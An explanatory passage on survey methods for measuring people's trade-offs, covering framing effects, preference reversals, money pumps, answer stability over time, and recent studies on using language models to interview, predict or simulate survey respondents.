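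In a choice experiment, people may judge a fee by how it compares with the other fees in the survey. Suppose the charity raises its fees from $5–$20 to $50–$200 and members respond only to a fee's position in the range. The estimated dollar values of forest and vaccination would be ten times as high, but vaccinating 100 children would still be worth 250 hectares. If the charity instead doubled all the forest areas and members judged those by position, the forest coefficient would halve, and vaccinating 100 children would appear to be worth 500 hectares. These are extreme cases, since most people probably pay some attention to the actual amounts.

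The order of questions can change both the prices people give and the ratio between those prices. Ariely and colleagues also asked people to price noises lasting 100, 300 and 600 seconds. People who started with the shortest noise asked for $3.78 for 100 seconds and $7.15 for 600, a ratio of 1.9. People who started with the longest asked for $2.01 and $5.16, a ratio of 2.6.

Order affects ordinary purchases too. In an experiment Jeremy Clark and Lana Friesen published in 2008, people would pay 2.40 Canadian dollars on average for a pack of orange juice when they valued it first, but only 1.67 after valuing larger bundles that contained it. The largest bundle was worth 2.9 packs of juice when the juice came first and 3.6 when the bundles came first.

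Early numbers can affect later answers. In another of the noise experiments, people considered offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order, each for a different noise. By the third noise, everyone had seen all three amounts, but people who started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who started at 90 asked for 63. The charity should therefore vary the order of its questions and check whether answers to the first question, which no earlier question could have influenced, give a different rate from the later ones.

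The form of payment can affect the answer, because a compulsory tax makes other people pay too and some respondents care about that. Kent Messer and co-workers tested this in 2010 by having groups of three vote on a shared benefit with real money. Each person stated the highest tax they would vote for, knowing that everyone would pay the same amount. People who stood to gain $8 would accept a tax of $8.14 on average when the others would also gain $8, but $7.78 when the others would gain only $2 and $5. The difference is small, but it suggests that people treat a fee on all the charity's members differently from a voluntary gift, even when they would pay the same amount themselves.

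**The status-quo label.** In the earlier choice experiment, the predicted share of members choosing neither package was 33 per cent. If calling this option "our current plan" added 0.3 to its utility, that share would rise to 40 per cent. An analyst can allow for this by giving the label its own coefficient. Without one, part of the label's appeal would show up in the coefficients on the option's other features. If the current plan always had the lowest fee, members would appear to care more about money than they do, and the estimated dollar values of both forest and vaccination would be too low.

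### Running a split-sample test

The charity can test for any of these effects by randomly dividing its members into two groups whose questionnaires differ in one element. It then calculates each group's exchange rate. It should compare these rates rather than the coefficients, because coefficients also shrink when people answer less carefully.

Suppose members who read about hectares protected would give up 250 hectares to vaccinate 100 more children, while those who read about hectares lost would give up only 150. If each estimate has a standard error of 30, the difference of 100 has a standard error of √(30² + 30²), or about 42. A difference 2.4 times its standard error would rarely happen by chance. The charity should report a rate of 150 to 250 hectares, depending on the wording, not just the average of 200. Adding the usual 95 per cent margin of error at each end widens the range to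 about 90 to 310.

A difference between versions may fail to reach statistical significance simply because the groups were too small. DeKay calculated that 240 people per version, making four choices each, would give an 84 per cent chance of detecting a small framing effect. With 60 people per version, the chance would be 20 per cent.

The charity can also test several elements in one survey by randomizing each independently. Two wordings, two cost ranges and two question orders make eight versions of the questionnaire, but half the members see each wording, so the comparison between wordings still uses the whole sample. Testing whether one element changes the effect of another takes a larger sample.

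A split sample shows how much wording affects the group's answers, but not which members it affects. A delegate acting for one person could ask her about the same trade-off in two wordings, with other questions in between. But if she notices the repetition, she may give matching answers just to be consistent.

### Deciding which differences to correct

Some differences are clearly mistakes, because people abandon one of their answers once they see the whole problem. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at the same time. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150, 73 per cent chose the sure gain and the risky loss, while only 3 per cent chose the risky gain and the sure loss.

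Combined, the popular choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether people win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. A delegate negotiating several deals at once should therefore show its members the combined result before asking what they prefer.

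Researchers also need to correct a difference caused by a random number, but they can't tell which answer is right. The students with low digits were no closer to a true price for the keyboard than those with high digits. Averaging the results from the different versions would only produce another arbitrary value. It is better to remove the number if the survey doesn't need it, and otherwise to use a realistic cost and explain where it comes from.

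Other differences arise because the two versions give people different reasons. The political scientist James Druckman distinguishes logically equivalent descriptions from those that emphasize different considerations. For example, aid to the poor can be presented as a humanitarian act or as government spending. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in a 2022 article that it can be rational to value an act differently under two descriptions, even when you know they describe the same act. His example is Agamemnon, the king in Greek tragedy, who can see killing his daughter as obeying a goddess or as murder.

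If members value a forest more when the questionnaire mentions the people who live there, they are responding to a relevant fact, and both groups should have been told it. If they would pay more through a compulsory fee than as a gift, the charity should use the rate that matches the payment in the actual deal. Averaging the two groups' answers would be wrong in both cases. But a rate that still depends on whether a complete description says "protected" or "lost" is much harder to defend, and the charity could show members both versions and ask them to settle on one answer.

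Some members may be unable to settle on a single rate. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. If a member's answers still change with the wording after she has read a full description and had time to think, the charity should record the range of her answers rather than assume that a better question would reveal a single rate.

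## Testing whether answers agree across methods and over time

The charity also needs to know whether its results depend on the type of question. Suppose members say they would pay $30 for a forest plan and $20 for a vaccination plan, but most pick the vaccination plan when asked to choose between them. Their delegate cannot tell which plan they value more. Slovic uses the term "procedure invariance" for the requirement that different methods of asking produce the same ranking. Psychologists call it a preference reversal when someone ranks A above B by one method and B above A by another.

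### Bets that people choose but price lower

Psychologists first demonstrated preference reversals with pairs of bets like this one:

- **The safe bet:** a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- **The long shot:** a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

Each bet is worth about $3.95 on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between the bets in six such pairs. About an hour later, the students imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, and in 83 per cent of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet in only 6 per cent of cases.

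The students had rated the strength of each preference, and their ratings were as high when they later reversed as when they were consistent, so they were not simply indifferent between the bets.

Reversals were less common in a second experiment, which asked what people would pay for each bet instead of what they would sell it for. Selling prices for the long shots had averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth, while buying prices averaged a few cents less. The gap between selling and buying prices therefore explains some of the reversals, but not all of them.

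In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the test in a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, 87 per cent of the gamblers who chose the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot.

### The attempt to remove the effect

Economists suspected that the students had not taken imaginary bets seriously. David Grether and Charles Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit the finding as applied to economics. They listed 13 possible flaws, including that people behave oddly when they know the experimenters are psychologists. They paid one group a flat $7 and let the other play or sell a bet for real money. To keep winnings from affecting later answers, they carried out only one decision, drawn at random at the end.

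The reversals remained, and the table shows how often people reversed in each direction, excluding ties. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, calculated these rates for Grether and Plott's experiment and for a later one by Werner Pommerehne and two co-workers, who used larger stakes.

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safe bet higher |
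|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, flat payment | 59% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, real bets | 73% | 13% |
| Pommerehne and co-workers, larger stakes | 48% | 13% |

Grether and Plott concluded that real money had strengthened the effect. Braga points out that this depends on how one counts reversals. The middle column gives reversals as a share of safe-bet choices, and people playing for real money chose the safe bet less often (36 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent). As a share of all choices, these reversals fell slightly with real money, from 29 to 26 per cent.

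The choice of measure also matters because random mistakes can look like a systematic pattern. Suppose everyone really prefers the long shot, but each choice and each comparison of prices has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. People would then choose the safe bet by mistake 20 per cent of the time, and in 80 per cent of those cases they would correctly price the long shot higher. Only 20 per cent of those who chose the long shot would price the safe bet higher. The two rates differ widely even though each kind of reversal makes up 16 per cent of all pairs of answers.

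Grether and Plott's real-money results don't fit this simple model, because the two kinds of reversal made up 26 and 8 per cent of all answers. A model with more mistakes in choosing than in pricing would come closer. Braga considers it an open question how much of the pattern is systematic, and Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to random choice combined with the form of the answer.

### Why prices and choices differ

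Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people asked for a price start from the amount they could win. For the long shot, they start at $16 and adjust down too little for the two-thirds chance of losing. For the safe bet, they start at $4, which is already close to what the bet is worth. People choosing between the bets have no such starting point. Psychologists call this scale compatibility, meaning that people give more weight to a feature in the same unit as the answer.

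In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) tested whether the prices were at fault or whether people's preferences really went round in a circle. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices them at $4 and $6. The researchers' method was to offer a sum between the two prices, such as $5, against each bet. The answers separate three explanations:

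- If she takes the long shot over $5, and $5 over the safe bet, her choices go round in a circle, because she also prefers the safe bet to the long shot.
- If she takes $5 over the long shot, her price of $6 was too high.
- If she takes the safe bet over $5, her price of $4 was too low.

Only 10 per cent of the reversals came from circular preferences. Nearly two-thirds came solely from people overpricing the long shot. "Overpriced" here means only that the price was higher than the person's choices implied, so the result doesn't show that the choices were correct.

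Other experiments support scale compatibility. Slovic describes one in which reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money. Reversals also occur without risk. Tversky and co-workers offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74 per cent of the time but put a higher immediate cash value on the later one 75 per cent of the time.

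The choice of unit can change a ranking if people give more weight to whatever resembles that unit. In *Preference Reversals in Monetary and Life Expectancy Evaluations*, Chapman and Johnson (1995) asked people to value health improvements, such as perfect eyesight, and commodities, such as a day's holiday in Bermuda. People valued the commodities more highly when answering in money, but the health improvements more highly when answering in life expectancy. The charity could in theory express its trade-offs in any unit, but asking members to value plans in children's lives might favour vaccination.

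Choices have a bias of their own. When neither option is clearly better, people tend to pick the one that is better on the attribute they consider most important, which is easy to do and easy to justify. Psychologists call this the prominence effect. Braga describes an Israeli study from 1988 that compared two road-safety programmes:

| | Expected deaths a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
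| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

When people chose between the programmes, 67 per cent preferred X. Others saw the same table with one cost missing and filled in the cost that would make the programmes equally good, a task called matching. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent preferred X.

Programme X prevents 70 more deaths for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per death. Most people's choices imply that they would pay at least that much to prevent a death, but almost nobody's matching answers do. Braga notes that the matching question didn't make clear what "equivalent" meant and that the answers had no real consequences, which may account for part of this gap. But similar, smaller gaps appeared for job applicants, flats and lawyers' services.

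The charity could see the same split if it asked some members to choose between plans and others to say how many hectares they would give up to vaccinate 100 more children. If members consider vaccination the more important goal, it will probably get more weight in the choices than in the hectare answers.

Adaptive surveys give results between those of choice and matching. Fischer and three co-workers tested this in 1999 with pairs of jobs, one offering more pay and the other longer holidays. When people simply chose, 63 per cent preferred the better-paid job. Matching implied that 23 per cent did, and a series of choices that narrowed down each person's exchange rate implied 37 per cent. In a second study, they mixed several series together so that people couldn't tell what the questions were narrowing down. The answers then resembled ordinary choices, with 52 per cent preferring the better-paid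 job. Software that narrows down a member's exchange rate may therefore produce a different rate if she notices what it is doing.

### Cleaner air, consumer goods and side-by-side comparisons

Environmental surveys combine both biases. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, compared improvements in air quality with improvements in consumer goods, such as a better camera or video recorder. Cleaner air did better relative to the consumer goods when people said which improvement was more valuable than when they said what they would pay for each. Cleaner air was also favoured when people were asked "For which of the two improvements would you pay more?", although that question was about payment.

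Prices favour the camera because people are used to thinking about cameras in terms of money (scale compatibility). Choices favour air quality because most people consider it more important (the prominence effect). A survey that uses only prices may therefore undervalue the environment relative to things people buy, while one that uses only choices may overvalue it.

Another difference is that people priced each improvement alone but chose between improvements side by side. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that this difference can reverse a ranking even when every answer is a price. He asked people to value two second-hand music dictionaries, one in perfect condition with 10,000 entries, the other with a torn cover and 20,000 entries. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the smaller one and $20 for the larger. People who saw both offered $19 for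 the smaller and $27 for the larger. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad.

John List found a similar reversal among sports card buyers bidding real money. One lot contained ten good cards, and the other had the same ten plus three poorer ones. People who saw both lots bid more for the larger one, but among people who saw only one lot, bids were higher for the smaller. Here the separate bids are clearly the mistake, because the larger lot includes everything in the smaller one. Alevy, List and Adamowicz, in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Nonmarket Valuation?*, brought preference reversals into the debate over environmental surveys.

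In contingent valuation, people usually judge one programme alone, while in a choice experiment they compare packages. A forest's area, like the number of entries in a dictionary, is hard to judge alone, and few of the charity's members will know whether 500 hectares is large. If each member values only one plan, a vivid detail such as a rare owl may count for more than the area. Side-by-side comparison makes the area easier to judge, but it may also exaggerate differences that members would never notice once the charity had carried out a plan. Side-by-side answers more closely match the task of a delegate that has to compare offers.

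### Leading a delegate in a circle

After one of the 1971 experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview with a student who had priced a long shot at 550 points and a safe bet at 400, but had chosen the safe bet every time. Lichtenstein sold him the long shot for 550 points, let him trade it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and bought the safe bet back for 401. He had agreed to every trade and ended up with neither bet and 149 fewer points, which made him what economists call a money pump.

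The same thing could happen to the charity's delegate if its instructions contain both a price list and a ranking. Suppose members valued a 1,000-hectare forest lease at $30,000 and a contract to vaccinate 400 children at $20,000 in a contingent valuation survey, but the same members preferred the vaccination contract in a choice experiment. The delegate uses the price list to buy and sell, and the ranking to make swaps. A broker then offers three deals.

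| Offer | Why the delegate accepts | What the charity has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the lease for $29,000 | The price list says it is worth $30,000 | The lease; $29,000 less cash |
| Swap the lease for the vaccination contract | The ranking puts vaccination higher | The contract; $29,000 less cash |
| Sell the contract for $21,000 | The price list says it is worth $20,000 | Neither; $8,000 less cash |

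Every step is an improvement under the delegate's instructions, yet the charity has lost $8,000 and gained nothing. The broker can repeat the cycle for as long as the charity has money. Nobody has to plan this, because three unrelated parties could make the same three offers.

Demanding more to give something up than one would pay to get it offers some protection. If members would pay $20,000 for the vaccination contract but would need $31,000 to give it up, the delegate will refuse the third deal. Some people in Chapman and colleagues' lottery survey lack this protection because they would pay more for a ticket than they would demand to give it up. A delegate acting for one of them could lose money by repeatedly buying and selling the same ticket.

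The charity can look for such cycles before instructing the delegate, by checking whether members choose the item they price higher. It could break a cycle by deleting the ranking or the price list, but it still wouldn't know which one reflected what members want. The student in the interview faced this problem. He accepted that his answers didn't fit together, but said he would lower his price for the long shot only "to make myself look rational", and insisted that he would still be happier playing the safe bet.

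### What practice and penalties change

In at least some experiments, reversals become less common as people gain experience. In Pommerehne and co-workers' study, one group answered all the questions twice and played one of its decisions for real in between. The usual reversals fell from 32.5 to 18.2 per cent of all answers, while the opposite kind rose from 5.6 to 8.4 per cent. The researchers measured reversals as a share of safe-bet choices and did not find the reduction statistically significant.

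Letting people trade is not enough to eliminate preference reversals. Slovic reports that reversals persisted in a 1986 experiment where participants could trade bets in a market, and in a 1985 experiment where researchers repeatedly took money from inconsistent participants by trading with them. Two other teams, including Cox and Grether (1996) in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, eliminated reversals using markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

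Without such penalties, people may have little reason to be careful. Glenn Harrison calculated in 1994 that inconsistent answers in one of the earlier experiments had cost participants an average of 0.64 cents per decision. Braga replies that the true cost could be several times higher, because Harrison could count only the part of each pricing error that showed up as a reversal. Braga also doubts that people had noticed the cost. If they hadn't, a larger cost would not make them more careful unless they also saw what they had lost.

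Familiarity with a good can matter more than practice with prices. *Improving Accuracy and Reducing Cost of Environmental Benefit Assessments* (Schulze, McClelland and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment on what people would pay to avoid tasting a bitter liquid. Those who had only read about it offered $2.60 on average, with a standard deviation of about $4.00. After a taste, the average was $2.27 and the standard deviation about $2.25. In a real auction, the average fell to $1.95, but the answers were as spread out as after the taste. Later experiments with more rounds of bidding narrowed the spread further.

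A wide spread of guesses can distort the average even if people are as likely to guess too high as too low. Schulze and colleagues explain that people whose guess would fall below zero usually answer zero, which raises the average. Suppose everyone would really pay $10 for a forest plan and $20 for a vaccination plan, but half of them overestimate each value by $15 and half underestimate it by $15. For the vaccination plan they say $35 or $5, which averages the correct $20. For the forest plan they say $25 or zero, which averages $12.50. The vaccination plan then seems worth 1.6 times as much as the forest plan instead of twice as much.

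### Asking the same people again

If a member chooses the forest on Monday and the vaccinations on Thursday, the charity has the same problem as when two methods disagree. When researchers repeat a contingent valuation survey, they cannot tell from the correlation between the two sets of answers which questions people answer inconsistently, or why.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether answers agree over time, using moral choices like those in a choice experiment. Participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognize the repeated questions.

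In one dilemma, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants, whereas patient B would gain 20 years and had one. But B had waited seven years, compared with five for A, and would be able to work more hours. People chose A 63 per cent of the time.

In the larger study, which analysed data from 52 people, participants departed from their usual answer to the three contested dilemmas 12 to 14 per cent of the time. On three easy questions, where nearly everyone agreed, they did so 1 per cent of the time or less. Only five people gave the same answers to all six questions every time.

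These figures make people look more consistent than asking each question just twice would. Someone who departs from her usual answer 14 per cent of the time has a 24 per cent chance of giving different answers on any two occasions (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). The sample may also overstate how consistent people are in general, because the researchers excluded 30 of their 82 recruits, who had answered fewer than half the questions.

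Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 in one dilemma. They were also less consistent when the two patients were nearly equal according to the weights the researchers had estimated for them. Some of this link is automatic because those estimates were based partly on the same answers, but it makes sense that people waver when the options are nearly equal.

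Repeated choice experiments are also hard to interpret when the options are almost equally attractive. The charity's model predicted that a member would choose package B over package A with a probability of 0.54. If she answered the same question twice, and the random part of her choice were independent each time, her answers would match only about half the time, even though her exchange rate had not changed. The charity should therefore compare the exchange rates from the two sessions as well as counting matching answers.

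Boerstler and colleagues made a similar comparison by fitting a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checking how often the models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed 83 per cent of the time on average. To see how much of the disagreement came from having so few answers per session, the researchers simulated someone who always followed a fixed rule. Models fitted to the simulated person's sessions agreed only 89 per cent of the time.

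More than half of the apparent instability could therefore come from the small number of answers, although real people's decisions may be harder to model than the fixed rule. Similarly, the weights in the heart-transplant study failed to predict about a quarter of people's new answers, but some of those failures may have come from people who would have contradicted themselves if asked again.

### Random error and changes of mind

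A delegate such as a charity should combine all of a member's answers if she wavers, because each adds some information. If she has changed her mind, it should use only her recent answers.

Two answers are too few to distinguish wavering from a change of mind, but a longer series can be enough. Suppose a member answers the same question in ten sessions and chooses forest eight times and vaccination twice. If she chose vaccination in the third and seventh sessions, she probably wavered. If she chose it in the last two, she may have changed her mind, since two randomly placed answers would both fall in the last two sessions only once in 45 times.

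Few members will complete ten sessions, so a less demanding check is to ask some questions twice in one session and again a month later. Researchers should space the repeated questions apart and change the order of the options. Disagreement within a session is mostly random error, because people rarely change their values in half an hour. If 10 per cent of answers differ within a session and 25 per cent differ after a month, some members' views or circumstances have probably changed. If the figure is 10 per cent both times, there is no sign that values have shifted.

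People can have good reasons to change their minds. A member who has read about a measles outbreak may come to value vaccination more, and an instruction based on her old answers would no longer represent her views.

### Whether people discover their preferences or construct them

Plott, who with Grether had failed to remove preference reversals, proposed in 1996 that people have consistent preferences but need practice to discover them. In his view, people make mistakes on unfamiliar questions and become more consistent with repetition, feedback and real consequences. The markets in which reversals disappeared and the bitter-liquid experiment, where a single taste made people's answers much less scattered, both support this view.

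Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argue that people often have no existing monetary value for the environment. People may care strongly about a forest without having thought about it in dollars, so they work out a figure during the survey, using whatever cues it provides. They say that survey designers should therefore work as architects helping people build a defensible value, rather than as archaeologists uncovering an existing one.

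In one experiment, people judged how serious different causes of death were for society. One group rated each death as a multiple of a $1 million loss, and the other as a multiple of a $10,000 loss. Both groups gave nearly the same multiples. For a death caused by alcohol, the first group's average was 0.91, or $910,000, and the second group's was 0.89, or $8,900. Across 34 causes of death, the two groups' average multiples had a correlation of 0.94.

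People may have ignored the dollar figure and used it as a label for "average". Either way, the dollar values were useless, but the groups agreed closely about how serious one kind of death was compared with another. This is somewhat encouraging for a delegate, which needs to know how much one value matters relative to another more than it needs dollar values. But in the road-safety study, two methods of measuring a trade-off gave very different results, so these ratios aren't always stable either.

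Gregory and colleagues would judge a survey by its procedure, because researchers can't compare its results with a true value if people construct their values. They recommend finding out which aspects of a good matter to people, asking about each aspect separately, and then combining the answers. They cite evidence that people who judge something complicated as a whole tend to rely on only a few of its features. Many economists took the opposite view, trusting people's valuation of a whole programme more than their valuations of its parts.

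The market experiments don't settle the dispute, because people can learn from penalties to be consistent without learning what they want. A person could escape the money pump by changing either the prices or the choices, and the answers would look equally rational either way. Repetition alone doesn't always help, since the arbitrary starting prices in Ariely and colleagues' noise experiment still affected people's answers after nine rounds. Most market experiments also used bets, which people can play many times in an hour, but people can't repeatedly make a decision such as protecting a forest and see how each attempt turns out.

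The charity could test the two views by giving all its members the same facts about forests and vaccines, having half practise with prices and half with choices, and then asking everyone the same new questions. If the two groups' exchange rates converge with practice, members are probably discovering something they already cared about. If each group becomes more consistent but settles on a different rate, the method has helped to create the rate. The charity should then show members both results and let them decide which rate the delegate will use.

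## Using a language model to ask the questions or supply the answers

Checking one member's exchange rate by several methods and on several days takes hours, and few of the charity's members will have the patience. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could reduce the work by interviewing the member, predicting her answers to questions nobody has asked her, or replacing all the members with simulated people.

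### Interviewing the person

Ordinary adaptive surveys offer only a fixed kind of question, while interviews let people explain themselves. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to combine the two. It keeps 200 guesses about how much a person cares about each feature of the options, and gives more weight to the guesses that fit the answers so far. Before each turn, it compares several kinds of question, such as a choice between two options, a comparison of two features, or a question about whether the person has a firm rule. It chooses largely by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about how the person would rank the options. A language model then puts the question into words. If the person replies in free text, the model turns the reply into a score for each feature, and these scores change the weights on the guesses much as a choice would.

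Suppose half the guesses about a charity member's exchange rate are 150 hectares per 100 children and half are 350. Asking whether she would give up 250 hectares for 100 children separates the two halves. Asking about 100 hectares is useless because she would say yes under every guess. Asking about rules can identify members who have no exchange rate.

The researchers had GUIDE recommend one of 75 investment portfolios to each of five invented investors, played by another language model. Each investor had hidden weights, so the researchers could calculate how far each recommendation fell short of the best portfolio. After one question, the average shortfall was 0.278 on their utility scale, compared with 0.678 and 0.651 for two earlier systems. After five questions it was 0.038, more than 90 per cent below both. Part of this advantage came from a national survey of American investors, and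 a charity is unlikely to have an equivalent. For some investors, the recommendations improved at first but got worse as the questions continued.

These tests used invented investors instead of people, and each investor had a fixed weight on every feature, as GUIDE assumes. Real people waver, react to wording and sometimes have no settled weight for a feature.

Interviews with real people have had less encouraging results. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten main questions and three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas in which values conflicted, and another model tried to predict their answers from the interview. It was right 40.0 per cent of the time, compared with 39.2 per cent when it had no information about the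 person. Choosing the other participants' most common answer was right 40.7 per cent of the time. Follow-ups tailored to the person worked no better than four fixed ones.

The main problem was that people had described their fears, habits and values only in general terms. For 85 per cent of the wrong predictions on multiple-choice dilemmas, a model that checked the transcripts found nothing that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives. For example, if a member tells an interviewer that she loves forests and worries about sick children, her delegate can't infer from that whether to give up 250 hectares of forest.

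Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, found that such interviews are better suited to discovering what customers need. They spent about $5,000 on each of three ways to question home-improvement customers: 139 interviews by a language model, 154 sets of fixed questions and 24 interviews by professionals. The model's interviews uncovered the most needs. The researchers then built "digital twins", language models given one person's data and told to answer as that person. Twins built from the model's interviews predicted people's reactions to new advertisements no better than twins built from the fixed questions. The charity could therefore use a model's interviews to find out which attributes matter to members, and then measure the trade-offs with explicit choices.

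The interviewer may also change the answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that discussing a dilemma with a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, although the researchers had told the models not to advocate values or recommend actions. The charity could test for this by having a model interview a random half of its members and giving the rest a written questionnaire.

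### Predicting answers the person has not given

Any method that learns from a person's choices has to start from some estimate of their preferences. Researchers usually base it on other people's choices, but a charity running its first survey has no such data. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) gets the estimate from a language model instead. Given a description of the choice and, where available, some facts about the person, the model predicts the person's trade-offs in everyday units, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. The method converts these figures into the coefficients of a choice model, then uses Bayes' rule to revise them as the person makes real choices.

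They tested the method on seven sets of human choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, with 100 people from each. Before the system had seen any of a person's choices, using the model's guess instead of a starting estimate that favoured no option raised the share of correct predictions by 5 to 40 percentage points. The top of that range slightly overstates the gain, because the starting estimate did worse than chance on that data set.

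The researchers also calculated how many people a survey would need to include to be as useful as the guess. On a score that penalizes confident mistakes, the guess was as useful as surveying about 6 to 40 people, depending on the data set. On the share of correct predictions, it was as useful as surveying at most about six people on every data set except the one on beer, where the figure was about 65. On three data sets, observing a single choice was enough to eliminate the gain in accuracy.

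Most of the guess's value came from knowledge of the task. On most data sets, it helped almost as much when the researchers left out the person's age, income and other details. A language model can work out that travellers dislike long journeys, but not how much a particular traveller dislikes them. The model's ranges for each trade-off were also far too narrow. In tests on the Swiss travel data, the researchers had to widen them about 16-fold before the system learned well from people's choices. If a model put a member's rate at 240 to 260 hectares, the same correction would widen the range to 90 to 410.

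Telling the model more about the person helps less than one might expect. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) separated each survey answer into the question's average answer and the person's departure from it. If members rate a forest plan 70 out of 100 on average and one member rates it 40, her departure is −30. A model that predicts 70 for everybody may have a small average error without capturing anything about how she differs from the others. In all four data sets they examined, predicting the average for everybody was more accurate than using the language model.

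Random error in people's answers doesn't explain this. In one data set, people answered some questions twice, and about 61 per cent of the variation in how they differed from the average was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, like a person's unusual dislike of one food. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part from a detailed profile of each person, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent. Two models that other researchers had trained further on human answers recovered even less than the versions without that training. A member's delegate is therefore likely to learn more by asking her directly about forest and vaccination than from a long profile.

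### Replacing respondents altogether

A model that predicts individuals poorly might still reproduce a population's average trade-offs. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave three models 240 choices between two hotel rooms and told them to decide for a user they knew nothing about. The researchers estimated willingness to pay (WTP) from the choices, as they would with human respondents. The table compares the results, in Hong Kong dollars per night, with those of a 2015 study of hotel guests, which Reusens and colleagues treat as a benchmark rather than the correct answer.

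| Feature | Hotel guests | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Each higher floor | 22 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 226 | 325 | 304 | 165 |
| Free use of a smartphone | 164 | 1,287 | 377 | 128 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |

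The models' trade-off rates were also wrong. Guests valued a harbour view about six times as much as a refundable booking, but all three models' answers implied that the view was worth less than the refundable booking. A delegate using the models' rates would give up the view to get a refundable booking, and most guests would object to that choice.

The value the models placed on a feature also depended on how much the prompt said about it. Removing the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the value of club access. Adding a passage about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled the value of the harbour view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. A landowner selling a forest to the charity's delegate could exploit this by writing a longer description.

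Information about the user pushed the values to extremes. When the researchers described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. When they described a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's implied value for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night, 29 times the price of the most expensive room. Several smaller models were unusable because they tended to pick whichever room was listed first.

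Political choice experiments have shown similar problems. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, reran six published studies with simulated respondents who had the same demographic profiles as the original participants. The five models often got the direction of an effect right but were much less reliable about its size, which is needed to calculate an exchange rate. None of them matched individuals' choices well enough to pass the researchers' test. Results also differed between models by more than sampling error would explain. The models may have got the direction right partly by recalling the published results, which could have been in their training data.

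Digital twins are meant to avoid generic respondents. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, built twins of 200 active members of a Reddit forum on computer monitors, using up to 1,000 posts and comments from each. For each choice, software retrieved relevant posts and a language model chose as that person might. To test the twins, the researchers found 163 comments in which a user had stated a preference between two versions of a feature, such as two types of screen, and gave the twins only earlier posts. They report that the twins predicted 87.73 per cent of these preferences, which would be 143 of the 163, but the paper counts 149 correct answers.

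Xuan and colleagues compare this score with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which is easy to beat. If most of the forum prefers the same type of screen, a model that always picked that type would also score well. The test also measures only which version people prefer, not how much of one feature they would give up for another. The researchers then estimated such trade-offs from 3,200 choices the twins made between whole monitors, and found that the type of screen was about twice as important as the refresh rate. They acknowledge that they did not compare those choices with the users' own.

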